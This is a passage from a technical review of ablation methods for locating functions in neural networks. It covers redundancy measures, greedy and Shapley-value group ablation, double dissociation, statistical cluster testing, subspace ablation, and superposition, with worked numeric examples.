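Safaai and colleagues measured redundancy throughout the three CIFAR-100 networks from their pruning comparison. For each feature map, they calculated its average overlap with the other maps in its layer:

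overlap(i) = the average over all other maps *j* of −½ · log(1 − r(i, j)²),

where r(i, j) is the correlation between the two maps' outputs. The overlap is zero if the map is uncorrelated with all the others.

They also calculated how much information pairs of maps share about the network's margin, taking the smaller of the two maps' own values as the shared amount. This amount was almost uncorrelated with the overlap (about 0.05), partly because the definition treats two equally informative maps as redundant even if they respond to different features. But a more sophisticated measure of shared information also had a weak negative correlation with overlap, about −0.2 in both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. A map's relation to the task is therefore a poor guide to whether other maps can replace it. Safaai and colleagues report that removal experiments support this distinction between task relevance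 and replaceability.

Averaging over all the other maps can hide a near-duplicate. In a layer of 512 maps, a map with a correlation of 0.95 with one other map and 0 with the rest has an overlap of about 0.002, while a map with a correlation of only 0.1 with all the others has an overlap of about 0.005. The first map would look harder to replace, even though it has a near-duplicate.

In early layers, a map's substitute was more often a single similar map, whereas in deeper layers it was more often a combination of several. Removing pairs would therefore miss more of the redundancy in deeper layers. Synergy among three maps also grew with depth relative to synergy between two. Near the input, the gain in information about the margin from the best pair to three maps was about 0.2 to 0.3 times the gain from single maps to pairs. Near the output, it was 0.4 to 0.55 times as much.

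*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) proposes a way of choosing feature maps that takes such combinations into account. It looks for a set of maps whose average activations have the largest covariance determinant, which is high when those averages vary a lot and in different ways. For two maps with a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r*, the determinant is 1 − r², so it is 0 for exact duplicates. In a larger set, it is also 0 if any map's average activation is a weighted sum of the others', even when no two maps are alike.

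The determinant depends on the size of the activations, so it fails the rescaling test. It also ignores the outgoing weights. The determinant for the two units is 0 in both original trouser cases, even though the network with a threshold of 2 needs both units until someone adjusts its weights.

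## Measuring the importance of a whole group

An experimenter can measure the joint damage of any group by removing all its units at once. The difficulty is choosing which groups to remove. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 feature maps, which form

(256 · 255 · 254 · 253 · 252) / (5 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1) ≈ 8.8 billion

groups of five. At one test per second, removing each of them in turn would take about 280 years, and there are about 30 million times as many groups of ten. Researchers therefore test only a small sample of groups. They remove units in random order, search for a harmful group one unit at a time, or use random groups to estimate each unit's share of the network's performance.

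### Removing units in random order

Morcos and colleagues removed units one after another in random order and recorded the accuracy as they went. They repeated this with ten different orders and averaged the results. The resulting curve shows the average accuracy after removing a random group of any size. To compare networks, they calculated the area under the curve. If the horizontal axis is the share of units removed, a network that stayed at 100% accuracy almost to the end would have an area close to 1, and a ten-class network that fell to chance accuracy straight away would have one of about 0.1.

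The first experiment compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or fully shuffled labels. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising the images. The memorising networks lost accuracy much sooner as units were removed. Accuracy was measured on the training images, because a network that has memorised random labels can't do well on new images.

The curves also differed between networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. In another experiment, they trained 192 networks with 96 combinations of training settings. The rank correlation between the area under the curve and test accuracy was 0.914. When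 they drew 48 of these combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was among the best five 83% of the time but was the best only 13% of the time.

Some of this correlation may arise because poor training settings lower a network's accuracy on both training and test images, and a curve that starts lower tends to have a smaller area. Morcos and colleagues normalise the area, which may or may not remove this effect.

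Dropout experiments by Morcos and colleagues show why removing only a few units can give a false impression of robustness. They trained MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% of the units switched off at each step. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until about the same share of units was removed. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels than in the others. The researchers suggest that a memorising network can withstand dropout by copying information to several units, but that training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires.

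A random-ablation curve describes the network as a whole and can't identify an important group. Suppose a class depends on two redundant units among the 256 in a layer. A random group of five contains both on average once in 3,264 draws, and a random half of the layer contains both about a quarter of the time. The network could therefore keep its accuracy through many random removals and still fail on that class if an experimenter removed those two units.

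### Removing the most harmful unit first

A greedy search looks directly for a group of units whose removal hurts performance on a class. The experimenter disables each unit in turn to find the one whose removal hurts most. With that unit still disabled, the experimenter tests each remaining unit, disables the one whose removal does the most further harm, and repeats. Finding five units among 256 this way takes 256 + 255 + 254 + 253 + 252 = 1,270 tests, whereas testing every possible group of five would take 8.8 billion.

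Zhou and colleagues ran this search in the last convolutional layer of their Places AlexNet, separately for each of the 365 scene classes. Removing the five units it found for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The intact network's average class accuracy was 50.6%, so removing ten of the 256 units eliminated about four fifths of it. Removing random units had almost no effect on accuracy.

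These figures are probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues don't describe using separate images to choose the units and to measure the damage. Suppose each removal turned about 1% of a class's answers from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right, at random. With 200 images per class, most removals would have little net effect, but the most harmful-looking of the 256 would appear to lower the class's accuracy by about 3 points. Removing five units chosen this way could appear to lower it by about 15 points, and that drop would disappear on new images.

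Comparing the result with random groups doesn't correct this bias, because the random groups weren't chosen for their effect on those images. As with the worst-hit class, the remedy is to choose the group using one half of the images and measure its effect on the other half.

A greedy search can also miss redundant groups. If two units are interchangeable, removing either one alone has no effect, so the search would find the pair only if it happened to remove one of them for another reason.

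### Sharing out the credit with Shapley values

Random removal orders can also give each unit a score. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. For the units of a network, the calculation has three steps:

1. Put all the units in a random order.
2. Remove them one by one in that order, and record how much the network's performance drops at each removal.
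3. Repeat this for many orders, and average the drops for each unit.

If *S* is the set of units still working after the removal of unit *i*, and V is the network's performance, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = the average over all orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)].

Ghorbani and Zou chose this score for its mathematical properties. The values of all the units add up to the difference between the whole network's performance and its performance with every unit disabled. A unit that makes no difference in any combination gets 0, and two units that are interchangeable in every combination get the same value. If the experimenter adds two measures of performance together, each unit's value under the combined measure is the sum of its values under the two. This is the only scoring rule that has all these properties.

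The two-unit trouser detector shows what the score leaves out. The table gives the drop in accuracy on trousers, in percentage points, as an experimenter removes one unit and then the other. The drops are the same whichever unit the experimenter removes first.

| Case | Drop at the first removal | Drop at the second removal | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 100 | 50 |
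| The network needs both units | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Each unit covers half the pictures | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each unit comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is always 50, half of the joint damage. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show whether the network can still work after losing one unit.

### Shapley values in a large network

Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 17,216 filters. There are far too many possible orders of removing the filters to test them all, so they used three shortcuts. They sampled random orders and measured accuracy on a fresh batch of 128 images for each one. They stopped removing filters once accuracy fell below a cut-off, and counted the remaining filters in that order as contributing zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once its value was clearly above or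 below that of the 100th most important filter, because they only wanted to identify the top 100. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Stopping early saves a lot of computation. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break the network, so more than 90% of the filters in each order don't need to be tested. But the scores therefore depend almost entirely on what happens when at least 90% of the network is intact.

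As a result, redundant units get much lower values in a network like this than in the two-unit example. Suppose the network recognises every picture of trousers until 10% of its filters are gone, and none after that. If either of two filters is enough, removing one does damage only when the other has already gone and both are among the first tenth removed. The chance of this is ½ × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%, so each filter's value is about 0.5 points. If the network needs both filters, removing one does damage whenever it is among the first tenth removed and the other is still in place. The chance of this is 9.5%, so each filter's value is about 9.5 points. The two cases no longer get equal values, and the redundant pair gets almost no credit, much as in single ablation.

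The scores were still good at finding groups whose removal damages the network. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the scores on 25,000 images and measured the damage on another 25,000, which avoids the bias of testing groups on the same images used to find them.

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
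| 20 at random | No change |

The random filters are a weak control. Many of the highest-scoring filters were in early layers, where removing a unit tends to do more damage whatever its role. Random filters from the whole network would more often come from later layers. A fairer comparison would draw as many random filters from each layer as the tested group has in that layer.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter to a single class. They left out the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and measured performance as the share of the class's images that the network recognised. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. Groups chosen by Shapley value did more damage than groups chosen by weight size, response size or the damage from removing each filter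 alone. This suggests that taking other filters' absence into account helps, but the comparison covers only four classes. Each class had 25 images for choosing the filters and 25 for measuring the damage, so a single image changes the measured recognition rate by 4 percentage points.

Removing the filters with the highest values doesn't necessarily do the most damage possible for a group of that size. When two units form a chain, both may get high values, but removing the second adds no damage once the first is gone. Removing the first along with an unrelated unit would do more damage.

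A filter's value also depends on the kind of performance measured. Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters higher for helping adversarial attacks succeed and lower for helping the network classify ordinary images accurately. The rank correlation between these scores and the original values was only 0.3. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attacks' success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. New attacks designed for the altered network could still succeed.

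Dropout changed the values in the direction expected from redundancy. Ghorbani and Zou trained two copies of SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, to tell men's faces from women's. They trained one copy with dropout, switching off half of its filters at each training step. The values in that copy were more concentrated around zero, and removing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest values, did little harm. But removing the 30 filters with the highest values still destroyed its performance.

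### Comparison with random groups

The damage from removing a group depends on its size and its layer, so the right control is random groups of the same size from the same layer. Hod and colleagues used 19 of these for each of their clusters of units. A cluster more harmful than all 19 is weak evidence alone, because an ordinary group would come first out of 20 about 5% of the time. Hod and colleagues therefore combined the ranks of all *n* clusters in a network into one number, the Fisher statistic:

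F = −(1/n) · Σ log p(i),

where p(i) is close to 0 if cluster *i* is among the most harmful of its 20 groups and close to 1 if it is among the least harmful. If the clusters were no different from random groups, F would average 0.98.

For overall damage, F was between 1.66 and 2.54 in VGG-16 and between 1.29 and 1.42 in ResNet18, depending on the clustering method. For comparison, F would be about 1.4 if one cluster in five were more harmful than all its random counterparts, rather than the one in twenty expected by chance, and the ranks of the rest were spread evenly.

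Hod and colleagues measured the damage on test images they had not used to form the clusters. In VGG-16, F for the gap between the most and least damaged classes was only 0.49 to 0.70, which fits their finding that the clusters were less class-specific than random groups.

### Whether a group is necessary and sufficient

A group of units responsible for recognising a class should be both necessary for recognising it and sufficient without the rest of the layer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested both in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 network trained to recognise the 365 scene categories in the Places dataset. They set units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network.

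Their main example is the ski resort class. Using training images, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on that class. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The effect of removing units together was measured on separate validation images, so the result is not due to selecting units whose removal happened to reduce accuracy on the training images.

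In this experiment, the accuracy on ski resorts is the average of two percentages, the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it does not label as ski resorts. Guessing would give 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
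| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

The evidence that the network needs the 20 units to recognise ski resorts is strong. The accuracy is the average of two percentages: the share of ski resorts recognised and the share of other scenes correctly not labelled as ski resorts. The second must be close to 100, because an intact network with 365 possible answers seldom mistakes another scene for a ski resort. An accuracy of 81.4% therefore means that the network recognised about 63% of the ski resorts, and 53.5% means that it recognised only about 7% after losing the 20 units.

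The evidence that the 20 units are sufficient is weaker. With most of the layer removed, the network may label many other scenes as ski resorts. If it recognised 95% of the ski resorts but also gave that label to 40% of all other photographs, its accuracy would still be about 77.5%. The very low accuracy over all classes would fit such a bias. Reporting the two percentages separately would show whether the 20 units can distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. The units also depend on the twelve convolutional layers before them, which Bau and colleagues left intact.

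The 20 units also matter for classes other than ski resorts. Losing about 56 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 0.15 points, but overall accuracy fell by 0.7, so most of the loss must have come from other classes. The groups must overlap, because with 20 units for each of 365 classes and only 512 units in the layer, the average unit belongs to about 14 groups. This fits the features the units detect, since snow and trees appear in many scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to many classes matched recognisable concepts better than those important to one class or none.

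In their second experiment, they chose groups of units by response instead of by the damage that removing them causes. They used a network that generates pictures of churches instead of classifying pictures, and selected the 20 units whose activity best matched the position of trees. Removing these units cut the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures and left other objects, such as buildings, unchanged. The group therefore contributes to generating trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must be able to generate them too.

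They also tested sufficiency by forcing 20 door units to a high activation at a chosen position. This usually added a door if the position was on a building, but almost never if it was in the sky or on a tree. The units can produce a door only when the rest of the network provides a suitable setting.

### Double dissociation

Ablating a group may badly damage performance on one task because the group is specialised for that task, because the task is fragile, or because the group is important to every task. Comparing the effects of ablating two groups on two tasks can distinguish these explanations. The table shows invented accuracy losses, in percentage points, for a network that recognises both faces and objects.

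| Explanation | Without group A: faces, objects | Without group B: faces, objects |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition is fragile | 30, 5 | 30, 5 |
| Group A matters more for both tasks | 30, 30 | 5, 5 |
| Each group matters mainly for one task | 30, 2 | 2, 30 |

The last row is a double dissociation, the pair of opposite lesions that neuroscientists treat as their gold standard. On one task, ablating the first group does more damage than ablating the second, and on the other task the reverse is true. This rules out the explanations that one task is more fragile or that one group is more important in general.

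Face and object recognition are a promising case because they seem to require different features. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise objects did poorly on faces, and that networks trained on faces did poorly on objects. Networks trained on both tasks split into separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in the design encouraged this. Dobs and colleagues found a similar division for other visual categories, though its strength varied by category.

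According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of face recognition use general visual processing, and only the final stages have components dedicated to faces. We would therefore expect a double dissociation after removing filters from late layers, but not from early layers, where both tasks depend on the same filters. The result also concerns two broad tasks, so it doesn't show that a network has separate groups for trousers and pullovers, which share many features.

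Ablation can produce a perfect double dissociation even when both groups contribute to both tasks. Suppose a network recognises a face when the evidence for it reaches 2, and group A supplies 3 units of evidence and group B supplies 1. For objects, the threshold is also 2, but A supplies 1 and B supplies 3. Removing A makes the network fail on faces but not on objects, and removing B does the reverse. Accuracy hides the smaller contributions, but measuring the network's outputs would reveal them.

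Neuroscientists have raised related concerns about lesions in the brain. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a study of artificial networks, cites research showing that single-lesion experiments can mislead researchers about causes, even when they are combined into double dissociations. In an artificial network, an experimenter can also remove A and B together, remove parts of each, or repeat the test in several trained copies.

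### Selecting groups by statistical testing

An experimenter who tests hundreds of groups will find some that look important by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a method that controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of selecting even one group that has no real connection with the target.

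CUTTIE arranges the units of a layer in a tree. It groups units with strongly correlated scores into small clusters, then merges these into larger ones until the root contains the whole layer. A unit's score can be its activation or its relevance, an estimate of how much of the network's output passes through the unit. CUTTIE then tests the tree from the root down, testing a cluster's subclusters only if the cluster itself passes.

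Each test checks whether a cluster carries information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks. It uses the scores of all the other units to predict both the target and the scores in the cluster. If the errors in the two predictions are correlated, the cluster contains something extra. For a layer with *M* units and an error rate of α, a cluster of |C| units passes if

p · M / |C| ≤ α,

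where *p* is the test's p-value. In a layer of 64 units with α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of 16 needs 0.0125, and a single unit needs about 0.0008. The guarantee requires one set of data for training the network, another for building the tree and a third for the tests.

Starting with large clusters helps to find redundant units. If two units are near-duplicates, neither adds much to the other, so both may fail when tested alone, but they can pass when tested as a cluster. In a simulation with pairs of units that detected strongly correlated patterns, CUTTIE selected a cluster within almost every pair at every sample size from 200 to 4,000. Testing each unit separately needed at least 2,000 examples to do the same. Selecting the units with the highest average scores, without a statistical test, included at least one wrong unit in almost every run.

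The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a convolutional network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types. CUTTIE used relevance scores to select 112 of the 352 units in the network's five convolutional layers, with at most a 2.5% chance of any false selection. Many of the patterns these units detect matched known binding sites for proteins that regulate genes in the corresponding cells.

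A cluster that passes is informative, but removing it may not harm the network. When CUTTIE uses activations as scores, it can select units that the network ignores. Relevance scores reduce this problem because they depend on how later layers use a unit, but the researchers did not remove the selected clusters to see whether the network performed worse. They evaluated the method only on DNA networks, so its value for image classifiers is unknown.

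The test can also miss important units, because it detects only correlations that remain on average. Suppose two units determine the class through an exclusive-or. When the second unit is off, the first is on for class A and off for class B. When the second is on, this relation is reversed. The two correlations cancel, so CUTTIE would reject both the single units and the pair, although removing either unit would reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

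## Groups of neurons compared with directions in activation space

The groups discussed so far consist of whole units. A network could instead carry out a function through a pattern of activity across many units that also serve other functions. In that case, no group of units would correspond to that function alone.

For each image, a layer with *n* units outputs *n* activations. We can treat this list as a vector *a*, a point in a space with *n* dimensions in which each unit is one axis. A direction *v* in this space is a list of weights, one per unit, whose squares add up to 1. The activity along the direction is

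v · a = Σ v(i) · a(i).

A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. Several directions together define a subspace. To remove one direction, an experimenter subtracts the activity along it:

a′ = a − (v · a) v.

For a single unit, this is ordinary zero ablation.

### Two functions shared by two neurons

Suppose the next layer uses two neurons to classify both a garment and its pattern. It outputs "trousers" if the sum of the two activations is positive and "pullover" if it is negative. It outputs "plain" if neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is positive and "striped" if it is negative. If the sum or difference is zero, it picks one of the two corresponding labels at random.

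| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trousers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Striped trousers | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Plain pullover | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Striped pullover | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Removing neuron 1 reduces the network to chance on both answers for plain trousers and striped pullovers, and removing neuron 2 does the same for the other two pictures. But the sum and difference of the two neurons' activations lie along directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, and an experimenter can remove either one separately.

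| Removed | Accuracy on garments | Accuracy on patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Direction of the sum | 50% | 100% |
| Direction of the difference | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows show a double dissociation, which removing neurons cannot produce here. Grouping the neurons also fails to reveal that the network has two separable functions. The neurons form one damage group because removing each one does the same damage, but they don't form a response group because their activations are uncorrelated.

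### Three levels of separation

In October 2026, Saha and colleagues argued that researchers often confuse two claims: that single neurons are not specialised, and that the network has no separate parts. To test the second claim, they multiply the activation vector by a square matrix, z = Qa. They then divide *z* into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. They allow three kinds of matrix:

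- a reordering, which only assigns each neuron to a block;
- a rotation, which turns the axes but preserves all lengths and angles;
- a general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, as long as the change is reversible and not too extreme.

Each kind includes the one before it. A function is removed by setting its block to zero and converting the result back into activations with the inverse of *Q*.

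They measure the separation with a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 ).

The terms marked "sel" are the losses of accuracy on each task when its own block is removed, and those marked "col" are the losses on the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller "sel" loss exceeds the larger "col" loss. In the garment example, the index is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the neurons and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the two directions.

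### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, whose neurons feed their activations back into the network at every time step. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 simple tasks. Two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger, share no computations.

Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. In the softplus network, 74% of the neurons varied much more in one of the two tasks than in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

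| Method | DDI with softplus | DDI with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Groups of neurons are enough to separate the two tasks well in the softplus network, but they fail completely in the tanh network, even though the tasks have separable subspaces there.

The neuron groups in the table are based on activity, which does not reliably predict the effect of removing them. Saha and colleagues therefore searched for a better assignment of neurons in the tanh network, but the index rose only to 0.08. They trained this search to find blocks that contain enough information for each task. A search that directly maximised the difference in damage might do better, but the index would have to be much higher to match the rotation.

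In another experiment, ten tanh networks had to output either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Rotation failed here too, as the index stayed near zero for both neurons and rotations with blocks of 2 to 50 dimensions. The general linear map reached about 0.28 with 15 dimensions. The table gives average accuracies.

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
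| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so each block is almost essential to its own task and nearly irrelevant to the other. The rest matters to both tasks, so the network doesn't divide neatly into a motion part and a colour part.

Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal. It accounted for 77% of the variation, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same was true of colour. A direction can carry a lot of information about a task and still be unnecessary for it, just as a neuron can.

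### Content and style in image networks

For image networks, Saha and colleagues tried to separate content (the objects and their layout) from style (texture, colours and artistic rendering). They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They then trained a matrix *Q* so that images with the same content were close in one block and images with the same style were close in the other.

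The test used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. For each image, it counted how many of the 99 nearest neighbours in each block shared the image's style. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block divided by that share in the content block. The content ratio is the equivalent for content. Both are about 1 if the blocks are no more selective than chance. Each cell gives the style ratio, then the content ratio.

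| Network | Reordering | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 1.10 / 1.02 | 7.23 / 2.56 | 16.08 / 5.26 |
| ConvNeXt-Large (convolutional) | 0.97 / 1.37 | 5.18 / 2.61 | 12.90 / 8.38 |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 1.36 / 1.13 | 3.48 / 1.62 | 9.90 / 3.73 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.29 / 1.04 | 1.15 / 1.08 | 1.17 / 1.17 |

In the first three networks, groups of neurons hardly separated content from style, whereas rotations and especially general linear maps did. None of these methods worked in ResNet-50, and the other ResNets gave similarly poor results. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that a linear map can't easily separate. This is a major exception, since ResNets are among the most common networks in ablation research.

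The abstract says that content and style "dissociate under subspace ablation", but these tests involve no ablation. The methods section describes ablation only for the recurrent networks; for the vision models, it describes image retrieval. The appendix adds more retrieval tests, such as one with the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, but doesn't report removing either block from a vision model and measuring the damage. In the discussion, Saha and colleagues call such a test a natural next step.

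The vision results therefore show where information about content and style is located, but not whether the network depends on it. The motion experiment is a good reason to distinguish location from dependence. A full double dissociation would also need a second task, because a network trained to name objects never has to classify an image's style. An experimenter could train a style classifier on the same activations and test whether removing each block impairs only one task.

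### Whether the learned map creates the separation

A general linear map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so one might suspect that training it could produce a separation in almost any network. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this:

- In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with exactly the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010.
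- When two of the 11 tasks shared much of their computation, no linear map gave an index above 0.052.
- With shuffled content and style labels, both ratios in Swin-Base stayed near 1.
- The method could not separate the exact content of a stylised digit from its category, which is right, since the content determines the category.

These controls rule out the simplest version of the objection, since a flexible map isn't enough by itself and the method sometimes fails when it should.

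However, a general linear map can separate any two quantities that can each be read from the layer as a different weighted sum of its activations. If these sums are u · a and w · a, and *u* and *w* are not parallel, there is always a reversible linear map whose first two coordinates are these sums. Shuffled labels don't test this, because they correspond to nothing in the images. The high retrieval scores for general linear maps may therefore mean little more than that content and style are both linearly readable. Fitting the same maps to an untrained network would show how much of the separation comes from training.

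The recurrent networks provide stronger evidence because they have to keep performing one task at every time step without the other task's block. But general linear maps also complicate removal here. If two directions are only 10 degrees apart, removing one while preserving the coordinate along the other can make the activity up to six times larger, so the damage could come partly from activations that the network never normally produces. A rotation avoids this problem, which makes the tanh network's index of 0.37 after rotation more convincing than its 0.47 with a general linear map.

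The training procedure also produces some of the improvement from level to level, because the more flexible maps start from the solutions of the less flexible ones, and Saha and colleagues keep the version with the best estimated separation. This is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.00 to 0.37, since they calculate the final index on new trials.

### Reasons to treat neurons as units

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether neurons are more interpretable than random directions in activation space, using the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. It counted how many visual concepts, such as lamps or wheels, matched the activity of a single feature map, then randomly rotated the layer's 256 axes, one for each feature map, and counted again. The number of concepts fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information.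 This contradicted an earlier claim that random combinations of units are as interpretable as the units themselves.

Zhou and colleagues compared single units with random combinations of units in AlexNet and ResNet-18. To remove a random combination, they rotated a layer's output at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the result back. Removing a single unit did clearly more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random combination, but only very slightly more overall.

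This result is compatible with that of Saha and colleagues. A random direction in a layer of 256 maps gives nearly every map a small weight, typically about 1/16, so it is unlikely to match any particular function. Zhou and colleagues show that feature maps are better than random directions, but they do not show that feature maps are better than directions chosen for a function.

Neurons are probably special because ReLU acts on each one separately. Suppose the values in the garment example are taken before ReLU. The two pullovers have the values (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so later layers can't tell plain pullovers from striped ones. If one neuron encodes the garment and the other encodes the pattern, the four pictures become (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and all remain distinct. The choice of axes therefore matters, although suitable biases could also prevent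 the loss.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove a general version of this. The only reversible linear changes before ReLU that have the same effect as some reversible linear change after it are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. In a small convolutional network, they applied either such a change or a random rotation before ReLU and retrained the later layers. The rotation did significantly more lasting damage.

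In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated one layer after another in a similar network and retrained the rest each time. The network made about as many errors as if the rotated layers had never been trained. These experiments show that the axes matter for computing a layer's output, but they don't show that each function has its own neurons, because after ReLU the next layer can use any direction in the output as easily as a single neuron.

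Removing ReLU also removes the neurons' advantage in interpretability. When Godfrey and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotating the block's output no longer reduced the number of interpretable units. But even before the rotation, this network had far fewer interpretable units than one with the ReLU.

However, it is not enough for the activation function to act on each neuron separately. Tanh does this, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) cites it as a function that should make activations cluster along the neurons' axes, yet Saha and colleagues found no separation between neurons in their tanh network. This may be because tanh is almost a straight line near zero (tanh(0.3) is 0.29). If most sums are small, rotating them before tanh gives nearly the same result as rotating the outputs afterwards. This is not true of ReLU, which bends sharply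 at zero however small the sums are.

Even in networks with ReLU, some neurons are easier to interpret than others. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that neurons whose activity rises and falls with the rest of the population tend to be less interpretable. Its explanation is that a neuron often active alone is more likely to represent a feature by itself.

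### More features than neurons

A layer may have to represent more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies how small networks do this through superposition. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions are not all at right angles, so the features share neurons and partly interfere with each other.

Two neurons can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activity along the three directions is 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The next layer's ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the correct feature. If the first two features are present together, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. This works well only if the features rarely occur together.

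Superposition limits what we can learn from removing any neuron or direction. Removing the first neuron eliminates the first feature but also weakens the other two to 0.75. Removing the first feature's direction has the same effect, because that direction is the first neuron's axis. However, Saha and colleagues point out that superposition doesn't rule out separate functions. Features could share neurons within one subspace while another function has its own subspace.

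Superposition may also help explain why separately trained copies of a network have different neurons. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two ResNet20 copies so that their activations matched as closely as possible. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained copies matched less well than two untrained ones. If both trained copies represent the same features but combine them differently in individual neurons, their neurons will differ.

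Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this explanation with sparse autoencoders in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Ideally, each number represents one feature.

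The first experiment used pairs of small networks that had to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair combined the features they shared in different ways. With 16 or 32 neurons, the autoencoders' numbers matched much better between networks than the neurons did. With 8 neurons they matched less well, possibly because the two networks represented few of the same features.

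In pairs of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders improved the match in a deep layer but worsened it in a middle layer. In vision transformers, they improved the match in both layers tested. Longon and colleagues suggest that deep layers represent more complex and rarer features, which are better suited to superposition. They also suggest that the autoencoders' errors outweighed the benefit in the middle layer of ResNet-50.

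Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so the autoencoders may have created new representations instead of recovering existing ones. The experiments also compare activations without removing anything, so they can't show that the recovered features matter to the task. An experimenter could test this by setting the value of one recovered feature to zero, reconstructing the layer's activations and measuring the accuracy on each class. The right baseline would be the accuracy with an unaltered reconstruction, since the autoencoder's errors can lower accuracy too.
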